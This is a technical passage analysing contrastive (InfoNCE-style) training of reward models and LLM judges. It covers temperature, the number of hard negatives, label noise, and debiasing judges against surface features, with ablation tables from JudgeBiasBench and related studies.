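This matters to a developer who continues training an existing reward model. At $\tau = 0.5$, a pair with the Skywork model's average gap would produce almost no push, while a pair with the other model's average gap would produce a push of about 0.1. Setting the temperature in proportion to the model's typical score gap makes more sense than copying a number from a paper.

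Liu and colleagues compared losses and found that adding a temperature to Bradley-Terry hardly changed the result, which is consistent with this picture. But each prompt had only one negative, so the temperature could not shift the push from one negative to another, and the comparison did not measure how much temperature matters with several negatives.

### Bounded scores cannot

A cosine score lies between −1 and 1, so the model can't enlarge its scores to make up for a high temperature. At best, the chosen response has a cosine of 1 and every negative has a cosine of −1. The gap is then 2, and the chosen response's probability is

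$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{-2/\tau}}.$$

| τ | 1 negative | 5 negatives | 58 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 60% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 92% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 99.97% | 99.8% | 98% |

With 58 negatives and $\tau = 1$, the chosen response can never get more than 11% of the probability, so even a perfect model would still receive large gradients. A probability of 90% is possible only if the temperature is 0.32 or lower. At $\tau = 0.02$, the value Sun and colleagues used for BBCritic, a cosine gap of 0.125 is enough to reach 90%.

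*Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) considers a positive item with cosine $C$ and negatives that all have cosine $-C$, so training should move $C$ towards 1. At $\tau = 0.25$, the gradient at $C = 1$ is about 0.003 with one negative and 0.04 with 15. The paper treats the second case as a failure because the gradient should disappear at the optimum. This seems a bit harsh, since the gradient with 15 negatives has fallen to 0.04 from 7.5 at $C = 0$. But with 1,000 negatives, the gradient at the optimum would be 2.0, which is a serious problem. The paper concludes that no single temperature works everywhere, and in its experiments the best value differed from task to task.

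The same temperature can thus have very different effects in the two designs. For a scalar model with the scores in the running example, $\tau = 0.02$ would turn the chosen answer's half-point lead into 25 units, and the polished wrong answer would get almost no push. If the polished answer were half a point ahead instead, it would get a push of nearly 50. Training would concentrate on negatives that outscore the chosen response and ignore the rest, at least until the scores had shrunk. Limiting scalar scores to a fixed range, for example with a tanh function, imposes the same ceiling as cosines do.

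### Which features the model learns

Harder negatives and lower temperatures can also change which features a model learns. The classic evidence comes from *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, in which Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) trained image models to match two altered versions of the same picture and tell them apart from other pictures. Each picture had one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. They then tested how well a linear classifier could predict each property from the model's vectors.

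At high temperatures, the vectors represented colour well but shape and texture badly. At low temperatures, they represented shape and texture better and colour worse. Sampling harder negatives had the same effect as lowering the temperature. Colour was the easy property, which a linear classifier could already read quite well from an untrained model. The model could rely on colour when the comparisons were easy, but had to use other properties when they were hard.

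Across 33 models trained with different settings, those with lower InfoNCE loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse, so a lower loss didn't reliably mean a better model. Comparing training losses is therefore a poor way to choose a temperature. The same score gap also gives a different loss at each temperature, so the losses aren't directly comparable.

Robinson and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the lost colour. They prove that a model that minimises the loss discards any features shared by the positive and all the negatives. The proof assumes unlimited negatives and evenly distributed features. The vectors all have length 1, and the best model uses the features that differ to spread them evenly over the available directions, so a vector's direction carries no information about the shared features.

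The proof doesn't carry over to reward models that give free scalar scores. If it did, training with rejected responses that all had the same length and formatting as the chosen one might remove the model's preference for length and formatting. But if the model adds 3 points to every long answer, and all the answers to a prompt are equally long, the 3 points cancel out of every difference between scores. The preference can then survive training, as Li and colleagues' results suggest.

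The model could still lose useful features. If all the negatives are fluent and on topic, training doesn't reward the model for recognising fluency or relevance. Updates aimed at small factual errors could weaken these abilities, since all the scores come from the same weights. Keeping a few easy negatives in the data seems like a low-effort precaution.

Robinson and colleagues' remedy was to make every comparison slightly harder. Before taking the softmax, they subtracted a small amount $\varepsilon$ from the positive's cosine and added $\varepsilon$ to each negative's, then averaged the resulting loss with the ordinary one. This improved the representation of colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures they tried. On ImageNet100, a standard set of photographs, accuracy rose from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%, depending on $\varepsilon$.

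This is a margin of $2\varepsilon$ on the score gap. A scalar model could meet a fixed margin by enlarging all its scores, so the benefit may not carry over to scalar models.

### Extra negatives as a margin

The number of negatives creates a margin of its own. Suppose all $n$ negatives trail the chosen response by the same gap $g$. The chosen response's probability is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{-g/\tau}}.$$

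Solving for the gap gives

$$g = \tau \ln\frac{n\,p}{1-p} = \tau \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \tau \ln n.$$

The first term is the gap the chosen response would need against a single negative. The second is how much the additional negatives increase that gap. The table shows the gap needed for a probability of 90% at $\tau = 0.5$.

| Negatives | Gap needed | Part due to τ ln n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0 |
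| 2 | 1.45 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 58 | 3.13 | 2.03 |

When the score gap between the chosen response and each of the $n$ negatives is the same, the loss is exactly a Bradley-Terry loss at temperature $\tau$ with a margin of $\tau \ln n$ subtracted from the gap. This margin is soft, unlike a hinge margin, because the gradient shrinks gradually as the gap grows and never reaches zero. Each doubling of $n$ adds $\tau \ln 2$ to the margin, or 0.35 here, so going from one negative to two adds as much as going from 50 to 100.

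A free scalar model can meet this requirement without improving its ranking, because multiplying its scores by 1.73 turns a gap of 1.10 into one of 1.90. So the margin alone is a weak reason to use more negatives. A better reason is that each new negative can contain a different mistake.

Noisy labels also limit how far the gap will grow. The best score is still $\tau$ times the log density ratio, however many negatives there are. Suppose the density ratio of the chosen response is nine times that of each negative. At $\tau = 0.5$ the best gap is 1.10 for any number of negatives, but the chosen response's probability falls from 90% with one negative to 82% with two and 64% with five.

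*Understanding InfoNCE* (Cheng, Wang and Zhang, 2025) derives a similar result for representation learning. Under its assumptions, the probability of a matching pair settles at $c_1/(c_1 + (n-1)c_2)$, where $n$ is the number of samples, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ measure how often the two items occur as a matching pair and as a non-matching one. In a small synthetic experiment, the measured probabilities were close to the predicted ones. The full extra margin therefore appears only when the model can predict the labels almost perfectly, which is more likely with constructed negatives than with human choices.

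### Easy negatives and computing cost

In practice the negatives are rarely equally hard, and the easy ones contribute little to the margin. The effective number of negatives is the number that would produce the same loss if all were as hard as the hardest one. It equals 1 divided by the hardest negative's share of the push. For the three negatives in the running example, it is 1.6 at $\tau = 2$, 1.25 at $\tau = 1$ and 1.05 at $\tau = 0.5$.

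Large numbers of easy negatives can also reduce the share of the push that goes to the hard ones. At $\tau = 1$, about 33 refusals with a score of −2.0 together get as much push as the polished wrong answer. Adding 33 more refusals to the example would reduce the polished answer's share from 80% to 44%. At $\tau = 0.5$, its share would fall only from 95% to 93%, so a lower temperature reduces this dilution.

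*Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation* (2021) measured how well a few negatives can replace many when a model matches a mention of something in a text to the right description among 128 candidates. It compared the gradient over all 128 candidates with the average gradient from small groups, each containing the right description and seven negatives. For a model that was right 60% of the time, the difference between the two gradients had a length of 166 with random negatives, 0.09 with hard negatives and 0.90 with a mix of the two.

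Seven hard negatives thus gave almost the same training signal as all 127, and mixing in random ones did little damage. The experiment covers only one model design and 64 mentions, but the differences are so large that the ordering probably holds more generally. It does not measure the effect of mislabelled negatives, which are more common among hard ones.

Additional negatives require much more compute in a scalar reward model than in a model with cosine scores. A cosine model can turn each text into a vector once and then compare it with every other text in the batch with almost no extra compute. A scalar reward model reads the prompt and response together, so each additional negative requires another pass through the network. Training on one chosen and five rejected responses takes about three times as much compute as training on a pair of similar length, or about as much as training on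 three pairs from different prompts.

Memory is another constraint, because computing any gradient through the softmax requires all the scores for a prompt. Zhou and colleagues processed four examples at a time on each GPU when they trained with the hinge loss. With the InfoNCE-style loss and the additional negatives, they processed one and accumulated gradients over more steps, presumably to fit the longer groups into memory.

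Adding negatives brought quickly diminishing returns in the one sweep on BBCritic, where going from 2 to 16 raised accuracy by less than a point. For scalar judges, Zhou and colleagues compared one, two and five rejected responses per prompt, but the share of those responses with injected surface features also changed, so their results can't separate the two effects.

### The best number when labels are noisy

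The usual theoretical argument for many negatives is that they allow a tighter lower bound on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. With $n$ negatives, InfoNCE gives the bound $\ln(n+1) - \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the InfoNCE loss, so the bound can't exceed 0.69 with one negative or 1.79 with five. But the argument assumes clean labels and randomly drawn negatives, and a reward model is supposed to rank responses, not estimate mutual information.

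In *Rethinking InfoNCE*, Wu, Wu and Huang (2021) studied what happens when some negatives are really positives. In news recommendation, for instance, the positive is an article a user clicked, and the negatives are articles the user saw but didn't click. The user might have liked some of those too.

In Wu and colleagues' model, a group of one positive and $K$ negatives has a reliable label if the positive is truly better than every negative. The group is useful for training if its label is reliable and the recommender gets it wrong. It is harmful if the recommender gets it right and the label is unreliable. Adding negatives creates more useful groups by making it harder for the recommender to get a group right, but it also makes unreliable labels more common. Wu and colleagues calculate the number of negatives that maximizes the difference between useful and harmful groups, after giving a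 small weight to the remaining groups.

They then trained models with different numbers of random negatives on three tasks and averaged five runs for each setting. They measured label quality by the AUC on the training data, which is the chance that a positive scores higher than a negative.

| Task | Training AUC with one negative | Best number of negatives |
|---|---|---|
| News recommendation | about 0.75 | 4 |
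| Film recommendation | about 0.95 | about 20 |
| Matching news titles to articles | about 0.998 | 180 |

Cleaner labels clearly went with a higher best number of negatives, as the theory predicts. The close match between the predicted and observed numbers is weaker evidence for the theory, because Wu and colleagues chose a key weight in their formula after seeing which value worked well in experiments. The comparison also covers only three tasks, which differ in more than label quality.

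The news result suggests that training can tolerate a lot of noise. Under the paper's assumptions, a clicked article grouped with four negatives is truly the best of the five only about half the time. If the theory applied to reward models, preference data with about three quarters of its pairs labelled correctly would also do best with about four random negatives.

Developers should probably use fewer negatives when the negatives are hard. If 5% of the negatives are false and the errors are independent, a group of five contains at least one false negative 23% of the time. In the earlier example, 29% of the rejected answers selected for high reward-model scores were false negatives. At that rate, a group of three would contain at least one 64% of the time, and a group of five 82%. A developer who wants several hard negatives per prompt should first spend money on checking them.

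Wu and colleagues also argue that the best number of negatives changes during training. Early on, the model makes so many mistakes that small groups are informative enough. Near the end, useful and harmful groups are about equally common, and adding negatives helps little. Their method raises the number from one to the estimated optimum over the first 10% of training, then slowly lowers it back to one. It did better than fixed numbers on news recommendation and title matching. With a similar schedule, a reward model would take less compute to train, since most steps would use fewer negatives than the maximum.

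### Do more negatives remove bias?

A theorem about training policies seems to imply that using more responses per prompt reduces surface biases. In *SWEPO*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) define the bias in an attribute such as length as the difference between its average in the policy's responses and its average in acceptable responses. They argue that with $k$ acceptable and $k$ unacceptable responses per prompt, the expected bias is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{k}$, so quadrupling the number of responses would halve this bound.

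The theorem gives no reason to expect that adding negatives to the InfoNCE-style loss will reduce bias. Its proof sketch relies on averaging over the $k$ acceptable responses, but here there is only one chosen response, however many negatives the developer adds. The theorem also assumes that the responses are independent random samples, which hard negatives are not. Random differences in length would partly cancel across thousands of prompts even with one chosen response per prompt. A dataset whose chosen responses are systematically longer is more worrying, and more samples from the same source wouldn't fix that.

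### Two recent ablations

Experiments with *STAIF*, the method for teaching language models to follow complex instructions, directly compare one negative with three. They measure two base models after the softmax stage alone and again after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of IFEval and IFBench prompts for which the model met all the constraints under strict grading.

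| Model and stage | IFEval, 1 → 3 negatives | IFBench, 1 → 3 negatives | CFBench, 1 → 3 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, softmax stage | 76.3 → 79.4 | 34.0 → 38.4 | 43 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both stages | 85.0 → 87.0 | 42.2 → 44.2 | 46 → 51 |
| Tulu3-8B, softmax stage | 76.5 → 80.1 | 31.6 → 35.0 | 30 → 33 |
| Tulu3-8B, both stages | 87.5 → 90.4 | 48.3 → 50.3 | 33 → 35 |

Three negatives did better on all 44 measures the paper reports. Many of these measures overlap and each result comes from one run, but such a consistent pattern is still unlikely to be due to chance.

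However, the cause may be the variety of the negatives rather than their number. Each of the three came from a different alteration of the instruction. One dropped half of the subjective constraints (such as "in an encouraging tone"), one dropped all of them, and one reversed their meaning. Training on all three therefore covers more kinds of mistake. To separate the two explanations, one could compare three different negatives in one softmax with the same three spread over separate pairs. The paper also didn't tune the number of negatives, so it doesn't show whether two would be enough or five would be better.

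*STAIF* differs considerably from reward modelling because it trains the policy that writes the responses, and its scores are log probability ratios. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so it can't rescale these scores as freely as a scalar reward model can.

Ju, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization*, found that the best number of negatives was in the middle of the range they tried. They trained a language model to write a short profile of a user from the user's past activity. A second, frozen language model then used the profile to distinguish the user's later activity from $K$ items that belonged to other users. It also did the reverse, picking out the profile given the activity. The higher the second model ranked the right item, the higher the first model's reward.

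In a comparison of 4, 8 and 16 negatives, 8 was best on all 11 measures. On a task linking research papers to their authors, accuracy was 79.6% with 4 negatives, 80.9% with 8 and 79.1% with 16. On a topic-tagging task, it was 88.9%, 89.4% and 88.6%, respectively. The differences are small, but the results are averages of three runs and the pattern is the same throughout.

Ju and colleagues think that four negatives made the ranking too easy, so most profiles got nearly the same reward. This could also happen with easy negatives in reward modelling. They attribute the decline at 16 negatives to the frozen model, which had to rank the whole list at once and became unreliable on long lists. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so it does not have this problem. Their method also uses a ranking measure as the reward in reinforcement learning, rather than a softmax loss. This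 evidence therefore does not support eight negatives as a default for reward models.

Ju and colleagues also varied how many of the eight negatives were hard, using a separate text-embedding model to find them. On the topic task, accuracy was 89.4% with no hard negatives, 89.5% with two, 89.9% with four and 89.8% with six. On the author task, it was highest with none, at 80.9%, compared with 79.8% with two, 80.1% with four and 79.9% with six. Among the settings with hard negatives, four gave slightly the best accuracy on both tasks. They suspect that the negatives the embedding model selects as hard often differ from those the ranking model has trouble with. Developers of reward models can avoid this mismatch by measuring hardness with the reward model itself.

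## Whether the method makes judges ignore surface features

Judges trained on negatives with surface features become much less likely to choose a worse response because it has those features. In the experiments so far, most of the improvement comes from the negatives and little from the softmax. It is less clear whether these judges ignore the features or penalise them, and the main measure of bias doesn't distinguish between the two.

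### A model with two features

Suppose a reward model scores a response as $aq + bs$, where $q$ is the response's quality (0 or 1) and $s$ is 1 if the response has some surface feature, such as bold type, and 0 if it doesn't. A model that ignores the feature has $b = 0$.

In each training group, the chosen response is correct and plain, (1, 0). One negative is wrong and plain, (0, 0), and the other is wrong with bold type, (0, 1). If the weight on correctness is $a = 1$ and the weight on bold type is $b = 1.5$, the three scores are 1, 0 and 1.5. At $\tau = 1$, the bold negative has a softmax probability of 0.547, which is also the gradient of the loss with respect to $b$. Training therefore lowers $b$ in this example, as intended.

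The loss keeps pushing $b$ down after it reaches zero. At $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the gradient on $b$ still has a magnitude of 0.212. Bold type appears only in negatives here, so penalising it lowers the loss, as with the "Certainly!" opening in the earlier example. The overshoot comes from the data rather than the softmax, since summed Bradley-Terry losses would give an even larger gradient at the same values, 0.269.

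In practice $a$ grows at the same time, which weakens the push. Under gradient descent with equal step sizes, $b$ reaches zero when $a$ is 3.28. The push is then only 0.035, but it never disappears. When $a$ reaches 6, $b$ is −1, so a right answer in bold scores 5 and the same answer in plain type scores 6. Hinge training with a margin of 1 would stop much earlier, at $a = 1.75$ and $b = 0.75$, leaving some of the preference for bold type.

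The remedy is to add an equal number of groups in which the chosen response has the feature. In these groups, the chosen response is (1, 1) and the negatives are (0, 1) and (0, 0). The table shows the push on $b$ when $a = 1$.

| Current $b$ | Plain chosen response | Bold chosen response | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.547 | +0.057 | −0.490 |
| 0 | −0.212 | +0.212 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.090 | +0.422 | +0.332 |

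The two forces cancel at $b = 0$, and the combined force pushes $b$ back toward zero from either side, so the model now does best by ignoring the feature.

In real data, bold type must be equally common among chosen and rejected responses with the same content, not just overall. Li and colleagues make this point about the distribution of lengths. If the chosen responses used bold type in every maths answer and never in chat, while the rejected ones did the opposite, the totals could match exactly, and a model would still learn to reward bold type in maths and penalise it in chat.

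### How JudgeBiasBench works

The most direct test of the method is JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues that covers 12 types of bias in four categories.

| Category | Types | Change made for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length, authority (citations), beauty (formatting), assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment, concreteness | Weaken the feature in the chosen response and add it to the rejected one |
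| Diversity | Gender, race | Add a statement such as "I am a woman" to the chosen response |
| Context | Bandwagon, superficial reflection | Tell the judge that most people prefer the rejected response, or insert "wait, wait, wait" before it |
| Presentation | Position | Show the rejected response first |

The last two categories apply only to generative judges, so scalar judges take only the nine tests in the first two rows.

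Zhou and colleagues started with 500 human-labelled pairs for each type. For all types except length, they left out pairs whose rejected response was more than twice as long as the chosen one. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite the pairs for the seven superficial types, with instructions to change as little else as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the changed pairs in the first two categories, and they kept only those where its verdict matched the original human label. This left 3,004 pairs for scalar judges. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that the feature was present in 95 and the originally better response was still better in 97.

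The main measure is the Bias Sensitivity Rate (BSR), the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. Zhou and colleagues use only originally correct verdicts to try to separate bias from lack of knowledge. Among existing scalar judges, BSR ranged from 11.4% to 26.6%, and accuracy on the original pairs predicted it poorly. For example, the Skywork and RewardBench 2 models from the earlier comparison of score gaps were almost equally accurate, but their BSRs were 11.4% and 23.3%.

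Even an unbiased judge would have a BSR above zero, because rewriting also changes wording unrelated to the feature. For the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, rewriting made 288 correct verdicts wrong and 243 wrong ones correct. That difference is barely distinguishable from chance (p = 0.056), so much of this model's 11.4% BSR is probably noise from the rewriting. A BSR near 10% may be close to the lowest a real judge can reach on this test.

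### The training negatives

For training, Zhou and colleagues used a separate set of ordinary preference pairs. They left each chosen response unchanged and had GPT-4o write additional rejected responses that look plausible, contain subtle errors and emphasise one of the surface features. GPT-4o also checked these responses and discarded 11.9%. In one discarded case, the user had written "I want to argue with you", and the supposedly bad response with attractive formatting was a useful guide to debating.

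To test whether GPT-4o was lenient towards its own writing, Zhou and colleagues repeated the check with a Qwen model. The two models agreed on 83.7% of the responses, which the researchers take as a sign that self-approval was not a serious problem. However, two verifiers that each accepted 88.1% of responses at random would agree 79% of the time. The human check of 100 accepted examples is better evidence. The original order of quality held in 96 of them, although the intended feature was present in only 87.

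Without the verification step, the trained judge did worse on JudgeBiasBench and on three of four general benchmarks. RMB fell from 71.6% to 70.3% and RM-Bench from 71.3% to 70.4%, while JudgeBench rose from 58.3% to 59.1%.

### Most of the gain comes from the data

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with both losses, with and without the biased negatives. The hinge margin was 1 and the softmax temperature 0.5. All figures are percentages.

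| Loss and data | Original pairs | Changed pairs | BSR | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, ordinary data | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 89.9 | 60.9 | 69.8 |
| InfoNCE, ordinary data | 74.3 | 58.4 | 30.4 | 87.4 | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Hinge, biased negatives added | 75.9 | 77.7 | 14.4 | 88.9 | 63.1 | 71.2 |
| InfoNCE, biased negatives added | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 90.6 | 58.3 | 71.3 |

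Adding the biased negatives lowered BSR by 18.9 points with the hinge loss and 18.2 points with InfoNCE. Switching from hinge to InfoNCE lowered it by 2.9 points on the ordinary data and 2.2 points on the augmented data. The added negatives therefore account for nearly nine tenths of the total drop from 33.3% to 12.2%.

Zhou and colleagues credit the remaining improvement to contrasting the chosen response with all the negatives at once. The table gives little support for this. On ordinary data, each prompt has one chosen and one rejected response, so InfoNCE is just the Bradley-Terry loss with a temperature of 0.5. It beats hinge by 2.9 points there, a larger margin than it has with several negatives. Its advantage on the augmented data could therefore come from using a logistic loss instead of a hinge loss.

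Training with summed Bradley-Terry losses on the same augmented data would distinguish between these explanations, but Zhou and colleagues don't report it. The main InfoNCE run used only two negatives per prompt, one original and one biased, so summed Bradley-Terry at the same temperature might give nearly the same result. Even the 2.2-point lead over hinge is only about twice the standard error from sampling the test pairs, and that standard error doesn't include variation between training runs.

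The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, trained with plain Bradley-Terry, are another reason to doubt that the softmax is essential. Their BSR was 11.4%, about the same as the specially trained Qwen judge's. They are stronger models trained on far more data, so the comparison is weak evidence about efficiency, but it shows that a pairwise loss can reach this level.

Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results to Qwen. BSR fell from 31.2% with hinge on ordinary data to 9.3% with InfoNCE and biased negatives. The RewardBench score hardly changed (89.4% to 89.9%) and the RM-Bench score rose from 67.3% to 70.1%, but the JudgeBench score fell from 60.6% to 56.6%. The two setups differed in both loss and data.

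Generative judges also improved, although Zhou and colleagues trained them with reinforcement learning and no contrastive loss. Qwen2.5-7B's BSR as a generative judge was 26.9% before training, 20.7% after training on ordinary data and 10.8% after training on data with biased negatives. A short first stage of imitating GPT-4o's reasoning had less effect, and alone it lowered BSR only to 26.4%. Leaving this stage out of the full procedure raised the final BSR to 12.7%. Removing the reward for well-formed output raised it to 13.6%.

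### More biased negatives and larger models

Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of biased negatives for each original one.

| Biased to original negatives | BSR | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:1 | 30.4 | 87.4 | 62.3 | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| 1:1 | 12.2 | 90.6 | 58.3 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| 4:1 | 11.3 | 89.1 | 57.1 | 71.3 | 70.0 |

The first biased negative brought almost all of the benefit. Adding three more lowered BSR by another 0.9 points, which could easily be noise, and results on all four general benchmarks got slightly worse. The larger $\tau \ln n$ margin with five negatives may also have contributed.

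The decline on JudgeBench matters because the benchmark tests difficult questions of knowledge and reasoning. Its percentages are consistent with a test of 350 pairs, in which case the drop from 62.3% to 58.3% would be only 14 verdicts, which is weak evidence by itself. But the Llama judge's score also fell by the same amount, and the generative judge's fell from 53.4% to 49.7% when its training included biased data. However, hinge training on the biased negatives raised the JudgeBench score from 60.9% to 63.1%. It seems likely that some of these judges became slightly worse at reasoning, but that this can be avoided.

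Too much biased data harmed generative judges more clearly. Raising the ratio of biased to ordinary pairs from 1:4 to 4:4 lowered their scores from 60.7% to 53.2% on RMB and from 79.7% to 75.2% on RewardBench, without lowering BSR.

The trained scalar judges' BSR stayed low from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with only small fluctuations, while their accuracy on the original pairs and the general benchmarks rose. Generative judges, by contrast, became less biased as they grew. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the scalar judges' training objective directs them towards comparing quality. An explanation less favourable to the method is that even a very small model can learn to recognise citations or confident phrases and mark them down.

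### Signs of overshoot

The judge trained with InfoNCE on biased negatives was right on 75.5% of the original pairs and 80.5% of the changed ones. The Llama version was right on 77.2% and 83.7%. It is odd that both did better on the changed pairs, since the changes were meant to mislead them.

The judge may have learned to penalise the features. In the superficial-quality tests, which make up 79% of the pairs for scalar judges, the feature is always stronger in the rejected response. A judge that penalises citations and bold type would do better on every such test. The training data encourage this because the added negatives emphasise the feature while the chosen responses are unchanged, much as in the one-sided groups of the two-feature model.

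The changed pairs may also be easier. The filter checked only the changed version of each pair and kept it if Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human label, which removed pairs that were still ambiguous after rewriting. An unbiased judge could therefore do better on the changed pairs without penalising surface features.

The accuracies and BSRs give a rough estimate of how many originally wrong verdicts became right. The paper reports the exact counts for the two Skywork judges.

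| Judge | Original pairs | Changed pairs | BSR | Wrong verdicts that became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, hinge, ordinary data | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% | 24% |
| Qwen, hinge, biased negatives | 75.9% | 77.7% | 14.4% | 53% |
| Qwen, InfoNCE, biased negatives | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 58% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 80.3% | 78.0% | 11.4% | 34% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama | 83.0% | 81.5% | 11.4% | 48% |

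The Skywork judges have about the same BSR as the specially trained InfoNCE judge, but they do slightly worse on the changed pairs. If the pairs had simply become easier, the Skywork judges should have gained too, unless their remaining biases cancelled the benefit. That is possible, since the Llama version still had a BSR of 20% for formatting. Overshoot probably explains part of the trained judge's five-point gain, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

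BSR can't detect overshoot on the superficial types. It counts only correct verdicts that become wrong, and a judge that penalises the feature will rarely switch to a wrong verdict when the feature is in the rejected response. Such a judge could get a perfect BSR while marking down every good answer that cites a source.

The gender and race tests could reveal whether a judge has learned to penalise identity statements instead of ignoring them. In these tests the statement is in the chosen response, while in the training examples it is in rejected ones, so a judge that penalised such statements would do badly. But Zhou and colleagues publish only an overall BSR for the judges they trained, and these two tests make up just 21% of the pairs. With an overall BSR of 12.2%, a judge's BSR on identity statements could be as high as 59% if it made no mistakes on the other seven types. That extreme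 is unlikely, but the results by type would be very useful.

Stable scores on general benchmarks don't rule out overshoot either. Li and colleagues trained two reward models on different halves of the same set of edited captions, split by whether an image-matching model could detect the edit. The models had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations.

### Tests where the feature can be on either side

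RM-Bench comes closer to measuring overshoot because it varies style in both directions. The better response is the more stylish one in the Easy split and the less stylish one in the Hard split. A judge that favours style does well on Easy and badly on Hard, and a judge that penalises style does the reverse. Zhou and colleagues report only the overall score.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports the splits for several ways to correct a trained reward model without retraining it. An older method, locally weighted regression, estimates how the score varies with length and subtracts that variation. The paper's own method, CIRM, identifies neurons whose activity at the last token correlates with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type. It then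 fixes those neurons at their median activity so they no longer respond to the feature.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2B | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, 2B | Length regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM, 2B | CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX, 7B | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, 7B | Length regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
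| FsfairX, 7B | CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Length regression made GRM nearly neutral, with almost equal accuracy on the Easy and Hard splits. The same correction clearly overshot with FsfairX, which went from 39 points better on Easy to 20 points better on Hard. The overall score moved by less than a tenth of a point.

CIRM mostly avoids the trade-off between the two kinds of test, as Shinoda and colleagues emphasise, but largely because it changes so little. On RewardBench pairs where the better response is shorter, FsfairX scored 77.93% with no correction, 78.02% with CIRM and 85.95% with length regression. On pairs where the better response is longer, the figures were 95.14%, 95.25% and 93.45%. Length regression gained eight points on the first group and lost less than two on the second, which many developers would accept.

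CIRM edits less than 2% of the neurons in either model and may miss features spread across more of them. Still, when Shinoda and colleagues used GRM to label training data for a Llama model, CIRM raised that model's length-controlled win rate on a chat benchmark from 37.5% to 41.9%. It needed no new negatives, but the features had to be chosen in advance.

Even a neutral judge may not be the right target. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared how often reward models and people prefer the version of a response with more of a given feature. They tested length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The judge compared the two rewrites, so both had any quirks that rewriting introduces.

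Reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people often preferred it too. The models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the structured pairs, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness. A judge that gave no credit for structure would therefore agree with people less often.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned reward models on additional pairs in which the response with the stronger feature loses. The average gap between how often the models and people preferred the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and the models' rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The smaller gap is better evidence of a real correction than a low BSR, because the gap would also grow if the models overcorrected and preferred the feature less often than people do. However, the training data were still one-sided,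 and about half of the gap remained.

### Teaching indifference with ties

Besides groups where the chosen response has the feature, a developer can add pairs labelled as ties. In the two-feature model, a tie between a correct plain answer and a correct bold one pushes $b$ towards zero, with a force of 0.231 at both $b = -1$ and $b = 1$.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) makes such ties by taking two answers to one question and pairing them with an unrelated question. Neither answer helps with the new question, so the reward model should score them equally, even if one has bullet points. The paper combines these pairs with others that differ mainly in a real aspect of quality. It notes that editing quality can accidentally change surface features too, and it uses the ties to stop the model from learning from those changes.

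In the two-feature model, a single weight covers bold type in every answer, so what the model learns from ties between useless answers also applies to good ones. A real reward model could learn that bullet points don't matter in irrelevant answers and still reward them in relevant ones. Ties between relevant answers would address this more directly, but someone would have to establish that the answers are equally good.

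### Pairwise training on biased negatives

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of data with an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. They first trained a language model to describe which behaviours a reward model scores highly. They tested each description by strengthening the behaviour in a low-scoring response and weakening it in a high-scoring one, and kept the description if the scores moved as predicted. To find biases, they looked at pairs that the reward model and people ranked differently. For one reward model, they found six suspect behaviours, including padding, polished language, repetition of the user's context and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty.

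GPT-4o then added one such behaviour to the rejected response in existing preference pairs. He and colleagues kept a pair only if a second call to GPT-4o confirmed that the chosen response was still better and that only the rejected one had the behaviour. They then continued training each reward model on 528 to 811 of these pairs, mixed with an equal number of general ones. A control version used the same total number of pairs, all of them general. The table shows the percentage score on JudgeBiasBench.

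| Reward model | Before | General data only | Biased negatives added |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

Training with a pairwise loss on fewer than a thousand biased pairs was enough to raise the two weaker models four to five points above the control. The Skywork model gained almost nothing over the control, perhaps because its original training data had already reduced these biases. JudgeBench scores stayed within about two points of their starting values for all three models.

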